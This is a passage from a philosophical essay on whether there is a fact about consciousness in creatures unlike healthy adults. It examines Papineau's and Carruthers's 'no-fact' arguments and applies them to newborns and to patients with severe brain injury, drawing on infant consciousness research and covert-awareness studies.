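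Papineau illustrates this with an example from Block. An Arctic people has a traditional word for whale oil, and traders introduce a petroleum product that looks the same and has the same uses. The word applies to the new product if it stood for anything with that look and use, but not if it stood for a substance with a certain chemistry or biological origin. The speakers had never needed to choose between these meanings, so their past use of the word probably does not settle whether it applies to the new product.

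Papineau says that whale oil is a better analogy than baldness, because baldness is a matter of degree, whereas the doppelganger has all of S and none of P. It is unsettled which kind of property the word "pain" refers to, so someone who agreed with Carruthers that consciousness is all-or-nothing would still have to answer the argument.

Many people will feel that pain is quite different from whale oil. Once speakers know the new product's chemistry, origin and use, they only have to decide whether to call it whale oil, but there still seems to be a question about whether the doppelganger is really in pain. Papineau thinks we feel this because we tacitly assume that pain is something over and above P and S. On his view, someone who keeps asking is like a speaker who knows everything about the new product and still wants to know whether it has the further property of being whale oil. He traces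 the assumption to the way phenomenal concepts quote experience. Thinking about pain with such a concept uses a pain or an imagined copy of one, and thinking about neurons does not, so any description of neurons seems to leave the pain out. A dualist can reject this diagnosis, but a materialist will find that harder, because she agrees that the further question could only be about the candidates themselves.

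### Antony's criticism

Michael Antony, in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006), concludes that the argument fails to establish that phenomenal concepts are indeterminate. One of his criticisms, which Chin reports, is that Papineau relies on theories that explain reference by causes or biological functions, and such theories are notorious for giving concepts too many referents. A standard example is the signal in a frog's brain that makes the frog snap at flies. The signal might stand for flies, for food or for small dark moving things, since these usually go together in the frog's pond. If such theories leave nearly every concept indeterminate, they can be expected to leave "pain" indeterminate too, and the problem may be with the theories rather than with the concept.

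Papineau could reply that when causes and functions don't settle what a concept refers to, our other beliefs and the experts we defer to can settle it for most concepts, such as "arthritis", but not for phenomenal concepts. He describes phenomenal concepts as crude tools that do their job well enough if they sort human states correctly. Chin thinks this begs the question, because if "this feeling" refers to a natural kind, we should let scientists supply the theory that the concept lacks instead of assuming it will never have one.

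Chin also argues against inferring that a term refers indeterminately to two properties from the fact that they always occur together. People of above-average height normally have thigh bones of above-average length, but "tall" does not refer indeterminately to both. This is a good counterexample to the general principle, but it is less effective against Papineau's whole argument. "Tall" has an obvious conceptual connection with height and none with thigh bones, whereas on Papineau's view "pain" has no such connection with either P or S.

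The philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested another consideration that might decide between S and P. As Birch explains, Shea thinks that a concept refers to the property that explains why our inferences with it succeed. We can predict, for example, that a person who consciously sees something is likely to remember it later, whereas a person who perceives it unconsciously probably will not. If S explains this success and P does not, the concept refers to S. Birch replies that both explain it at different levels, S through its connections with the organisation of memory and P through its connections with the neurons that carry out remembering. To decide between them, we would need similar inferences to succeed for creatures with S but not P, and we can't count those as successes without assuming that the creatures are conscious.

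Birch's reply seems right about P and S, because one realizes the other, but it does not extend to all of Papineau's candidates. Two patterns of organisation may differ only in how much detail they include, and one may include just enough to explain the link between experience and memory. Birch himself thinks Shea's suggestion might work against Carruthers, whose difficulty concerns how closely an animal's workspace has to resemble ours. Antony is right that Papineau has not proved that the concept is indeterminate, but his objection does not identify anything that would make the concept refer to S rather than P.

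### From pain to being conscious at all

Someone could accept that there is no fact about whether the doppelganger is in pain and still insist that it either feels something or feels nothing. Its experience might be too unlike ours to count clearly as pain but still be an experience. In *Theories of Consciousness*, Papineau compares being conscious with having a shape. Anything conscious is in some particular conscious state, such as pain, just as anything with a shape has some particular shape, such as a square. He says that theories of what it takes to be conscious at all answer "a question that isn't there".

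His reason in the 2003 paper is that the argument about pain applies unchanged to the general concept of consciousness. We form this concept from examples of human experience and use it to sort human states. Scientists who look for what these states have in common will find a physical property, the patterns of organisation it realizes, and the other candidates described above. He thinks the phrase "something it is like" is no more precise, because we learned to apply it to the same examples. He adds that the doppelganger itself "definitely feels as it does", and that only our concept is vague.

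But the evidence about being conscious at all is poorer than the evidence about pain. A person can say that she is not in pain at the time, but she can say that she was not conscious only afterwards, from memory. Chin also points out that scientists do not normally ask people whether they are conscious, and rely partly on observers' judgments. Poorer evidence eliminates fewer candidates, which supports Papineau's claim that several remain, but it also means that a creature must have more properties before it is definitely conscious.

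The argument needs adjusting before it applies to an octopus, which lacks the detailed organisation of a human brain. Birch supplies a less detailed candidate, a function such as entry to a global workspace, and contrasts it with the neural mechanism that carries out this function in humans. The mechanism seems to depend on the neocortex, so birds, fish and octopuses probably lack it, but many of them may have the function. If both candidates remain, there is no fact about whether animals with the function but not the mechanism are conscious.

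Other mammals may also share the mechanism. If they do, and these are the only two candidates, then a monkey with both is definitely conscious, although Carruthers says there is no fact about whether it is. Papineau seems to go further. *No way in to Moggy's mind* (2003), a Times Higher Educational Supplement review of his book, reports that he counts cats among the undecided cases. To reach that result, he needs a candidate that humans have and cats lack, such as a capacity for higher-order thought or some finer detail of the human brain.

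### How Papineau and Carruthers protect humans

On Papineau's argument, someone can be definitely conscious even though no particular property is definitely consciousness. A creature with all the candidate properties is conscious whichever of them the word "conscious" picks out, and a creature with none of them is not conscious. Whether a creature is conscious has no factual answer only when it has some of the candidates but not others. Healthy adults who are awake have them all, so they are definitely conscious. By the same rule, a stone is definitely not conscious, although Papineau lists stones among the beings across which he thinks our words draw no sharp line.

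Papineau also needs a reason to trust other people's reports when he refuses to trust the doppelganger's. He says we have good evidence that normal humans are physically alike in the relevant respects. If consciousness is physical, beings who are alike in these respects have the same experiences, so normal humans mean the same thing by "pain". This argument gives no reason to trust the reports of an adult who differs physically in a relevant way, such as one with a silicon replacement for damaged pain mechanisms.

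Bermudez (2004), in *Vagueness, phenomenal concepts and mind-brain identity*, argues that Papineau's views are inconsistent with each other. Papineau says that pain is identical with some material property and that our concept of pain refers to that property. This seems to require a material property that the concept definitely refers to, but Papineau also says that the concept is vague and that there is no such property.

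Mole, in *Supervaluation for Papineau's Phenomenal Concepts*, defends Papineau with an example about beer. A multinational takes over Jones's Brewery and moves production elsewhere. There may be no fact about whether the new beer is Jones's beer, because nobody had settled whether the name was tied to the old manufacturing process. But someone who pointed at a pint before the takeover and said "This is Jones's beer" still spoke truly, because the sentence was true on every acceptable way of making the name precise. This is the test for truth in supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness. "Pain is some material property" passes the test because pain is P on one reading and S on another, but "Pain is P" and "Pain is S" both fail because neither is true on every reading.

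Some people dislike a theory on which there is such a property but no true answer to which one it is, though supervaluationists already accept a similar result about heaps. They say that some number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap, but that this isn't true of any particular number. Mole adds that Papineau need not adopt this as a general theory. He need only say that, on every acceptable way of making a phenomenal concept precise, the concept refers to a material property. That answers Bermúdez, and it gives healthy adults the same security as the pint poured before the takeover.

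In his positive argument, Carruthers instead holds that there is a fact about whether healthy adults are conscious because they can judge their own perceptual states to be "this". On Papineau's argument, a person who never made such a judgement could still be conscious, as long as she had every candidate property. The doppelganger should therefore be conscious on Carruthers's view, like any machine organised as we are, whereas Papineau's view implies that there is no fact about whether it is conscious, because it lacks P.

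They may also disagree about an adult who can still see and feel pain normally but can no longer think about her own states. Carruthers's positive argument does not cover her. On Papineau's argument, her status depends on whether higher-order thought is still a candidate. If it is, she has one candidate and lacks another, so there is no fact about whether she is conscious. If further research ruled it out and she had all the others, she would be as definitely conscious as anyone else.

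Papineau's protection can also fail for one kind of experience at a time. If only a person's pain mechanisms are abnormal, there may be no fact about whether she is in pain. There is still a fact about whether she is conscious, because the rest of her brain has every physical candidate for consciousness. Carruthers's positive argument does not separate kinds of experience in this way, because a person who cannot reflect on her perceptual states at all cannot judge any of them to be "this".

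Unlike the doppelganger, a newborn baby is made of the same materials as an adult, but she may still lack P. P is whatever physical activity matches adult reports, and an immature brain may not be capable of it. The more detail we include in P and S, the less likely a newborn is to have either. Papineau writes of "normal humans" but does not say how much detail the candidates include, or whether a healthy baby counts as normal.

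## Newborns and young children

Newborns are an odd case, as Passos-Ferreira (2023) points out in *Are Infants Conscious?*. We were all newborns once, but babies do not retain memories of particular events, so we cannot remember whether being one felt like anything. We have to study newborns from the outside, as we would an octopus. Passos-Ferreira concludes that newborns are conscious, but on the no-fact view there may be no fact about whether they are.

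### What a newborn has and lacks

Carruthers accepts that his counterfactual fails for a newborn, as it does for a monkey, because a newborn cannot think of her hunger as "this". The negative argument also applies to her. Of the consumer systems Carruthers lists, she lacks verbal report, probably lacks awareness of her own mental states, and has only rudimentary memory and executive function. In some respects a monkey is closer to a human adult than she is. For example, experimenters can train monkeys to press a key when they have not seen a stimulus, as Passos-Ferreira notes, but young infants cannot press keys.

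Frohlich mentions in *New research sheds fresh light on the mystery of infant consciousness* that until about ten months, babies can hear differences between foreign vowels that adults miss. So babies seem to have plenty of the fine-grained, nonconceptual content that Carruthers's theory requires, but it is unclear whether anything broadcasts that content, and to what.

Papineau's argument depends instead on how far a newborn's brain already does what an adult's does. Passos-Ferreira describes a 2015 brain-imaging study of pain in which Goksan and colleagues poked newborns and adults with a retracting rod. Eighteen of the twenty brain regions active in the adults were also active in the newborns, who responded to a force of 128 millinewtons much as adults did to 512. The other two regions, the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, are involved in emotion and motivation. Their inactivity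 in newborns may not matter much to Papineau, because the morphine patients he discusses still felt pain when it no longer bothered them. A more serious worry is that most of the active regions also respond to sudden sounds and lights, so their activity does not show that a baby is in pain.

A newborn almost certainly lacks higher-order thought, which is one candidate for what consciousness is, so she is like the adult who can no longer think about her own states. There could be a fact about whether she feels pain only if research ruled out this candidate, and scientists would have to do that research on people who can report what they feel.

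### Whether babies have a workspace

When an adult sees a briefly flashed face, a wave of electrical brain activity called the P300 appears about 300 milliseconds later. If a second image masks the face so that the adult misses it, the wave does not appear. In *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants*, Kouider and colleagues (2013) looked for a similar wave in 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months by showing them masked faces at different levels of visibility. In all three age groups they found a late, slow wave that changed sharply around the expected threshold for seeing, rather than just growing in step with visibility. The wave was weak in the five-month-olds and began at around 900 milliseconds. In the older infants it was more sustained and began at around 750 milliseconds.

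This looks like a slow form of ignition. But Science News' *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies' brains* quotes the neuroscientist Charles Nelson, who was reluctant to infer from similar brain activity that infants and adults perform the same mental operation, because such responses change so much in the first few years of life. The wave is also an imperfect guide to consciousness in adults. Passos-Ferreira cites a review by Koch and colleagues, who report that a similar wave occurs in some comatose patients and is missing in some conscious adults.

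Passos-Ferreira describes a different test in *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?* It uses only sounds and works from the first week of life. The listener hears four identical sounds and then a different one. The different sound is a local surprise, and even an unconscious brain may respond to it. After many repetitions, the different ending becomes the pattern, and five identical sounds become a global surprise. To detect it, the brain has to track the pattern across several groups of sounds. Comatose patients and sleeping or inattentive adults do not show the late response to a global surprise. Basirat and colleagues found such a response in three-month-olds, between 800 and 1,000 milliseconds after the sound, and Moser and colleagues later found one in awake newborns.

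Moser's group also reported a response to global surprises in foetuses from 35 weeks of gestation. Those foetuses did not respond to the local surprises, though, and may have heard each group of sounds as a single unit. The result for newborns is stronger, since nobody has yet found a clearly unconscious brain that detects global surprises. For Carruthers's purposes, it shows that information reaches some kind of memory that spans several seconds, but not that the information reaches anything that can reflect on it.

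In adults, the brain network that is active during mind-wandering becomes less active when the networks used for attending to the outside world become more active, and vice versa. Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness*, found an immature version of this arrangement in nearly 300 full-term newborns and in 73 babies born early and scanned at the equivalent age. They add that the system still has to change substantially before it resembles an adult's. Scans of this kind show that long-range connections exist, but not that any particular content travels along them, and in some cases such connectivity seems to be present without consciousness.

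Frohlich and Bayne (2024), in *Markers of consciousness in infants*, think that no single measure of consciousness can be trusted when carried over from adults to babies. They propose looking for a cluster of markers. If many different markers appear at about the same age, we can infer that consciousness is present by then. One marker is the attentional blink, in which noticing one thing makes a person miss the next. With the same set-up, the blink lasts 200 milliseconds in adults and 1,200 milliseconds in five-month-olds. Another is a speech illusion in which seeing moving lips changes the syllable a listener hears. It appears reliably from five months, and in adults it disappears when the lips are hidden from awareness. Frohlich and Bayne conclude that infants are probably conscious by five months, if not earlier. They leave pain out of the cluster because they know of no well-confirmed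 way to distinguish pain in young infants from the mere detection of damage.

The markers give conflicting evidence. Adults fail to see an object if four dots around it stay on the screen slightly longer than it does, but Passos-Ferreira cites work by Nakashima and colleagues in which infants under seven months were unaffected by the dots. The usual explanation is that the dots interrupt signals returning from higher visual areas to lower ones, so younger infants may not have these return signals. According to one family of theories, conscious vision requires them. Passos-Ferreira suggests that infants may have an early set of return signals, which is enough for vision, and lack only a later set. She admits that this is speculative.

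If consciousness begins at a definite time, this scatter is measurement error, and better markers should reduce it. A defender of the no-fact view can say that several things develop at different ages and that none of them is uniquely the arrival of consciousness. The infant data fit both views. At least for Papineau, they also limit how long the period with no fact about whether a child is conscious could last, because a child who acquired all the candidates for consciousness in the same week would spend only a week in it.

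Global workspace theorists cannot yet say whether a newborn has a workspace in the relevant sense. *Consciousness in the cradle* (2023), a review by Tim Bayne and colleagues, describes the dispute between those who think consciousness begins at birth or shortly before and those who think it requires abilities that no child has before her first birthday. Some kind of workspace linking the parietal and prefrontal areas seems to exist from birth, but Bayne and colleagues are uncertain whether it counts, partly because supporters of the theory have never specified exactly what makes a workspace "global". They treat this as a gap that the theorists could fill. Carruthers thinks it could be filled only by stipulation, and we cannot tell from the evidence on babies which view is right.

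For *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (2026), Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers questioned 247 people who had registered for two consciousness conferences in 2025. Asked whether newborns are typically conscious, 75 per cent said yes, 9 per cent said no and 16 per cent chose "agnostic/other". Only the last option suited someone who thinks there is no fact about whether newborns are conscious, so at most 16 per cent of respondents expressed that view. The largest group, 44 per cent, dated the start of consciousness to late pregnancy.

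These figures also limit how far the instability objection can rely on newborns, because the objection needs humans about whom there plainly is a fact. In the same survey, 92 per cent said that at least some cats are conscious, and cats are among the animals about which Carruthers and Papineau deny that there is a fact. The two questions differed in wording and options, so the comparison is rough. Still, someone who accepts the no-fact view about cats is unlikely to abandon it because of newborns, though three-year-olds are a harder case for the view.

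### The older objection about babies

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in that state. In David Rosenthal's version, it does so by having a thought about the state. A newborn does not seem to have thoughts about her own mental states, so it appears to follow that she feels nothing even when she screams. Many critics have taken this as a reason to reject the theories.

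Rocco Gennaro defended higher-order theories by arguing that the thoughts they require can be very simple, and that infants acquire the mental concepts they need within the first year. Uriah Kriegel argued that a baby's state might represent itself without using any concepts. Carruthers, who then held a higher-order theory, accepted the conclusion that infants are not conscious and tried to explain why it seems incredible. He suggested that when we wonder what another creature's perception is like, we imagine having it. The image we form is itself conscious, so the creature's perception seems conscious too. He gives this explanation for animals in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, and Passos-Ferreira reports that he said the same about infants.

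In that paper Carruthers allows that an animal might have globally broadcast states but no conscious ones, because it lacks a faculty for higher-order thought. He has since come to think that consciousness is globally broadcast nonconceptual content. For babies, this changes the answer from "they have no experiences" to "there is no fact about whether they do". If newborns have no experiences, then the surgeons who still operated on infants without anaesthetic in the 1980s caused no felt pain. On the no-fact view, it is neither true that those infants felt pain nor true that they felt nothing, so the view does not support the claim that they were unconscious of the surgery.

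The same evidence can also lead to different conclusions under the two positions. In the earlier paper, Carruthers says that if chimpanzees turned out to have higher-order thoughts, they would also be conscious. By the same reasoning, proof that newborns have no such thoughts would show that they are not conscious. On the no-fact view, the question of whether newborns are conscious would still have no answer. Proof that one-year-olds do have such thoughts would show that they have determinate experiences according to the positive argument, but perhaps not according to the negative one, since their other consumer systems would still be immature.

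A defender of the no-fact view who wants to exclude fewer children can therefore use Gennaro's reply. If a ten-month-old can think of her own perceptual state as "this", however crudely, the counterfactual may be true of her. Kriegel's reply does not help, because Carruthers's test is about judgements, and a state that represents itself without concepts involves no judgement.

Passos-Ferreira objects that higher-order theories require too much, since people often have sensory experiences without thinking about them. Carruthers can now agree, because in the positive argument reflection allows our concept of experience to apply definitely to a mind, but isn't part of experience itself. This makes his account of adults more plausible, but it helps little with newborns. When parents say that their screaming newborn is in pain, their claim is now neither true nor false, rather than false.

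### Crossing from no fact to a fact

Nearly every human crosses Carruthers's line, but a monkey never does. Black thinks an adequate theory should specify when humans acquire consciousness. On the no-fact view, there is no such point. At most, there is a time after which it is true that the child is conscious, preceded by a long period when this is neither true nor false.

Carruthers's two arguments imply different ages for the end of that period. On the positive argument, it ends when the child can think about her own perceptual states, which on Gennaro's account could be before her first birthday. The negative argument requires her consumer systems to match those of a mature human. Passos-Ferreira cites evidence that the density of connections between nerve cells peaks at about three months in sensory areas and about fifteen months in frontal ones, and brain networks keep maturing through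 childhood. Carruthers's phrase "fairly mature" leaves unclear how much of this development must be finished.

It is also unclear whether there could be a first moment at which there is a fact about whether a child is conscious. If there were, she might go to bed with no such fact and wake up definitely conscious, although her brain had changed no more than on any other night. It is more natural to say that the boundary is blurred, so that for some months it is unclear even whether there is a fact. This does not refute the no-fact view, just as the lack of a sharp boundary for baldness does not stop some men from being clearly bald.

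Papineau can easily accept the blur. Suppose, with invented ages, that three candidates survive: a pattern of activity in the sensory cortex that begins at birth, a workspace that begins at five months, and higher-order thought, which begins at three years. A foetus is definitely not conscious, because it has none of these, and a four-year-old definitely is, because she has all three. Between birth and three years, there is no fact about whether the child is conscious. If research on adults eliminated higher-order thought, that period would shrink to the first five months. By the supervaluationist test that Mole uses in Papineau's defence, it is true that the child became conscious at some time in her first three years, because this holds whichever candidate we choose, but it is not true of any particular day that she became conscious then. Each candidate would also develop gradually, so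 all these dates would be blurred.

Reissland (2026), in *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?*, finds that theoretical models differ both in their conception of consciousness and in when they place its emergence. On Papineau's picture, the second difference follows from the first. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, a 2025 review, notes that many researchers regard the connections between the thalamus and the cortex, which form around week 25 of gestation, as a foundation for consciousness. Others start from the brainstem, which is active earlier. *When does consciousness arise?* sets out a brainstem-based model published in 2026. It describes consciousness as unfolding along a continuum, and names the third trimester only as the most likely period if one has to choose.

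Carruthers's all-or-nothing premise rules out a continuum of that kind. He could instead locate the vagueness in whether a child is mature enough for the counterfactual to be evaluated. But if it is unclear whether a two-year-old is definitely conscious, it is hard to see how it could be clear that her consciousness has a sharp boundary.

Alternatively, Carruthers could say that a child's experiences become definitely conscious at a sharp event, such as the first time she thinks of an experience as "this". That would explain why the change happens at that moment. Yet an itch she had a minute earlier may have been exactly like the one she first thought about. Carruthers also counts adults' experiences as definitely conscious when they are not reflecting on them, because they could reflect. So the ability to reflect must be what matters, and children acquire abilities gradually.

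### Whether an adult can say "I felt pain as a baby"

A man might learn that surgeons operated on him without anaesthetic in 1981, when he was two weeks old, and ask whether he felt it. He is asking about something that happened to him, and this seems to give him a claim to an answer that nobody has when the question is about an octopus.

Carruthers's test cannot settle whether a man felt pain when he was operated on as a baby. The baby was the same person but had a different mind, and supposing that the baby had the man's present dispositions changes that mind as much as it would if the two were strangers. Even if the man somehow remembered the operating theatre, his image of it would be conscious now, in an adult workspace, which would not show that the original state was conscious. On Papineau's view, he felt pain on some acceptable readings of "pain" and perhaps not on others. So neither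 "I felt pain as a baby" nor "I felt no pain as a baby" is true, although he can truly say that he felt pain at the age of ten.

The man probably cried and pulled away, and his cortex probably responded to the incision. According to Carruthers, once he knows all such facts, there is nothing more for him to know. His sense that something is missing may come from picturing himself on the table with the mind he has today. His presence settles the matter only if there was already someone there for whom the incision felt like something, which is the point in dispute.

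The same difficulty arises in hospitals, where Frohlich and Bayne say clinicians must weigh the pain a newborn might suffer against the harm anaesthetics might do. A doctor who accepts the no-fact view cannot ask how probable it is that the baby feels pain, because on that view there is no fact about whether it does. She would have to base her decision on the baby's distress, its stress responses and the effects on its later health. She may often choose the same treatment, but for different reasons.

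### Counting the concepts she will have later

A defender who cannot accept this conclusion about newborns might appeal to their future. A newborn cannot yet think of her experience as "this", but in a few years she will, whereas a monkey never will. Perhaps that is enough to give her a determinate experience now.

Suppose two newborns have identical brains today, but one will grow up and the other has an undetected heart defect that will kill her in a month. A nurse pricks each baby's heel. If future capacity determines present experience, the first baby is definitely in pain, but there is no fact about whether the second is, even though their brains and behaviour are the same. Repairing the second baby's heart next week would make it true that she had been in pain today. Very few people would accept that, and materialists have particular reason not to, since they think that what a creature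 feels depends on its physical state at the time. Even Papineau's candidates that involve history concern a creature's past, not its future.

A subtler version of the proposal uses Carruthers's own test. Evaluating the counterfactual for a monkey requires imagining a creature that has never existed, whereas a baby will grow into a child with the right dispositions. By then, however, the newborn's state has gone. The four-year-old can judge that her present hunger is like this, but that judgement is only about her hunger at four. It would apply to the newborn's hunger only if that was a state of the same sort. If something settled that it was, the newborn would be definitely conscious whether or not she lived to be four.

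## Patients with severe brain injury

Unlike a newborn, an adult with a severe brain injury once had a mature workspace, and doctors often can't tell how much of it is left. Before the injury she could think of her own pain as "this", and if she recovers she may be able to say what her weeks in hospital were like. A defender of the no-fact view might hope that these differences give her a determinate experience that a baby lacks. The defender doesn't need this argument for some patients, whose whole workspace has survived and who have lost only the ability to show it.

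### The clinical categories

Neurologists classify these patients by arousal (roughly, being awake) and awareness. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins 2026) gives the usual definitions. A patient in a coma shows neither. A patient in a vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, opens her eyes, yawns, and sleeps and wakes in cycles, but shows no awareness of her surroundings. She may grimace or cry, which many neurologists regard as a reflex that does not involve the cortex. A patient in a minimally conscious state shows slight or fluctuating but reproducible signs of awareness.

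The minimally conscious state covers very different people. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, separate "minus" patients, who may follow a moving object with their eyes but don't obey commands or speak intelligibly, from "plus" patients, who do at least one of those two things. A patient has emerged from the minimally conscious state once she can use common objects properly or correctly answer simple yes-or-no questions about her situation. People with locked-in syndrome are fully aware and have lost only the ability to move, usually everything except their eyes, so they don't belong in any of these categories.

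Hawkins equates awareness in these definitions with what philosophers call subjective experience. But examiners diagnose patients by scoring their behavior, so a patient who is aware but cannot act scores the same as one who is not aware. *Temporospatial Nestedness in Consciousness* describes how researchers later added a third dimension, the ability to make a motor response, which allows for a patient who is aware but cannot respond.

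### Imagining tennis

Before 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen looked for hidden awareness by playing speech to patients. According to Scientific American's *Do Brain Scans of Comatose Patients Reveal a Conscious State?*, a 30-year-old man incapacitated by a stroke showed the same brain response to ambiguous words as healthy people who understand them. When Owen told neurologists and anaesthetists that the man was perceiving speech, they asked, "but is he conscious?"

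Owen needed a task that a patient could do only by cooperating. In 2006 he and his colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who was in a vegetative state five months after a head injury. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that each task increased blood flow in particular regions of her brain, much as it did in healthy volunteers. In a larger study in 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues found that about one patient in ten could do something similar, and one patient used two kinds of imagery to answer "yes" and "no". Hawkins adds that a more thorough bedside examination showed that another of Monti's patients, who had been diagnosed as vegetative, was minimally conscious, so a careful doctor could have learned without a scanner what that patient's scan showed.

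Doctors call this condition cognitive motor dissociation, or covert awareness. Bodien and colleagues measured how common it is in 353 adults at six centres, half of whom had traumatic injuries. Within seven days of a bedside examination, each patient heard instructions, such as to imagine opening and closing a hand, during a brain scan, an electrical recording from the scalp, or both. Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) responded covertly. The reported percentages imply that this group included roughly a third of the patients in a minimally conscious state minus and a fifth of those in a coma or vegetative state.

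We cannot infer from these figures how common covert awareness is in hospitals generally, because the patients were a convenience sample, and those with long-standing injuries had all survived long enough to reach a specialist centre. The proportion who responded covertly ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another, and the centres used different tasks and analyses. But the positive results are hard to explain as accidents, because a patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and keep up the effort for minutes.

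### Blocked output and a damaged workspace

Suppose one of the 60 patients has a pain in her leg. Nobody at the bedside knows, and without a scanner nobody may ever know. If her workspace is intact, the no-fact view implies that she is definitely conscious and that the staff are unaware of this fact. Covert awareness is therefore not a counterexample to the view. Doctors' uncertainty about unresponsive patients does not support the view either, because doctors are often uncertain about things that are determinate.

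A covert response shows that speech has reached a patient's systems for understanding, memory and intention. It does not strictly prove that the whole workspace is intact, because the task does not test whether she can think about her own perceptual states. She probably can, since deliberately calling up an image of a tennis court and holding it in mind already involves attending to her own imagery. Papineau would want to know more about her brain, because damage may have removed one of his physical candidates for consciousness even if activity in a few regions resembles a healthy volunteer's. Her case is harder for him to assess than that of his imagined patient with a silicon prosthesis, because we would know how that patient differs physically from other people.

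Other patients have lost parts of the workspace itself. Perceptual content may reach memory but not planning, or reach several systems for a second or two and then fade, or everything may work except reflective thought. The no-fact view implies that, for at least some of these patients, better instruments could show exactly which systems still receive which contents, and there would still be no fact about whether the patient feels anything.

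The tests are much better at finding patients whose output is blocked than at finding those whose workspace is damaged. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who did obey commands or speak at the bedside, and only 43 of them passed the scan or the recording. In earlier studies, between 70 and 100 per cent of healthy volunteers passed. The two methods agreed hardly better than chance. A patient might fail because they were tired, did not understand the language, lost track of the task partway through, or had little or no workspace. The analysis might also have missed a real response, since researchers set strict criteria to avoid false positives.

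*Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who covertly follow commands from patients whose brains process language but show no sign of conscious processing. The patients in the second group may not all have damaged workspaces. Hawkins describes a 2005 study in which minimally conscious patients heard relatives read personal stories. Their language networks responded much as healthy people's did, but not to meaningless speech sounds. A patient with an intact workspace who was too tired for the tennis task would respond to the stories too. Owen's sceptics could ask whether any of these patients was conscious, and the tennis task gave an answer only for those who passed it.

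Another kind of test does not require the patient to do anything. A magnetic coil gives the cortex a brief pulse, and electrodes on the scalp record how the rest of the brain responds. A computer works out how far it can compress the recording. The recording compresses well and gets a low score if the response stays local or is much the same everywhere, while a widespread and varied response gets a high score. Researchers call this score the perturbational complexity index, and *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness* notes that single-number measures like this dominate empirical work on states of consciousness.

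Since the test needs no language or effort, it can find patients whom the tennis task misses. But researchers set the threshold by testing people who can say, then or afterwards, whether they were experiencing anything. A high score is good evidence that a patient's brain still works like the brains of people who give such reports. If a patient with a damaged workspace scores in the middle, we can't check what her score means, because we have no undisputed cases of that kind. *The entropic brain today* (2026) remarks that researchers have used responsiveness to a controlled disturbance for "defining and measuring" conscious level. On Carruthers's view, anyone who applies a threshold to a patient with a damaged workspace is defining her conscious level rather than measuring it.

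Because the two groups are hard to tell apart, one practical question is easier for defenders of the no-fact view. Hawkins recommends considering pain relief for every patient with a disorder of consciousness, whatever the scans show. A doctor who accepts the no-fact view can agree, because any unresponsive patient might be one whose output is blocked, and there is a fact about whether such a patient is in pain. She can reason about how likely this is, as any other doctor would. She loses this reason to consider pain relief only when she knows that a patient has a fragmentary workspace, which at present she rarely will.

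### Three patients and the counterfactual test

A reader of Carruthers on The Brains Blog mentioned several kinds of brain damage but did not analyze them. Carruthers's counterfactual test gives a result for a patient only if we can suppose that she has my dispositions to judge while her mind stays much as it is.

A man with severe aphasia may be unable to understand or produce speech but still find his way home, cook, and point to the tooth that hurts. If people can think "this" about a toothache without words, he already has the relevant dispositions and counts as conscious under the test. If such thoughts depend on inner speech, we would have to restore his language to give him my dispositions, and the counterfactual could not be evaluated. His pointing doesn't settle which is true, since someone can locate a pain without reflecting on it as an experience. The test therefore makes his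 consciousness depend on a disputed question about language and thought, which seems to have little to do with whether his tooth hurts.

The negative argument is stricter. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers says that we cannot separate the states our phenomenal concepts pick out from their causal roles. Those roles include being available for verbal report, which the aphasic man has lost. But Black reports that in 2018 Carruthers allowed for minds so like ours that they count as conscious on "any reasonable way of weighting the different components". A man who has lost only language would pass this test, unless some reasonable weighting makes verbal report indispensable. If he passes, a creature can lack one of our consumer systems altogether and still be definitely conscious, and this must apply to nonhumans too. Carruthers expects very few animals to qualify, if any. To defend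 this, he would have to show that a chimpanzee differs from us by more than the aphasic man does.

In akinetic mutism, which can follow damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain's midline, a patient is awake but hardly moves or speaks. She might still be able to think of her thirst as "this" but have no drive to think anything, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile although it won't break. Carruthers counts a healthy adult's experiences as conscious even when she isn't reflecting on them, because she could, so he would have to count this patient's experiences as conscious too. Alternatively, the injury might have destroyed her ability to reflect along with her drive to do anything, in which case the test gives no result. Patients in these two conditions might behave in exactly the same way, so a doctor might not know whether there is any fact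 about whether a patient's experiences are conscious.

This patient's case also depends on what counts as "receiving" a broadcast. A reader asked Carruthers whether a content could enter the workspace and have no effects. He replied in *The Positive Semantic Argument* that neural signals, unlike letters, cannot lie unopened in a letter-box. He holds that a broadcast always affects the systems downstream, even if something quickly suppresses the effects and the person neither reports nor remembers the content. He allows that there could be conscious contents of that kind, but says we could believe in them only because a theory implied them. If a suppressed effect is enough, a patient with akinetic mutism may have a complete set of consumer systems, even though most of them do almost nothing with what they receive, but if the systems also have to work properly, her set is incomplete. Global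 workspace theory leaves this question open, because in healthy adults the broadcast reaches the systems and they work properly.

The minimally conscious patient is the hardest of the three for the no-fact view. Suppose a woman follows her own reflection in a mirror but never obeys a command, and researchers somehow know this is all she can do. Giving her my dispositions would mean restoring most of the mind she has lost. The counterfactual therefore can't be evaluated, as it can't for a monkey, and on this view there is no fact about whether seeing her reflection is like anything. Yet her diagnosis means that she shows signs of conscious awareness. Carruthers would have to say that "she is minimally conscious" is neither true nor false if it is about experience, though it may still usefully describe what she does.

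A patient in a minimally conscious state plus raises a further difficulty, because her responsiveness fluctuates. She may squeeze a hand on request at ten o'clock and fail to at noon. On Carruthers's view, if she keeps the ability to reflect all day but cannot always use it, she is definitely conscious at noon too. If the ability comes and goes, there is a fact about her experience at ten but none at noon. A newborn crosses Carruthers's line only once, but this patient might cross it several times a day while a pain in her hip seems to continue.

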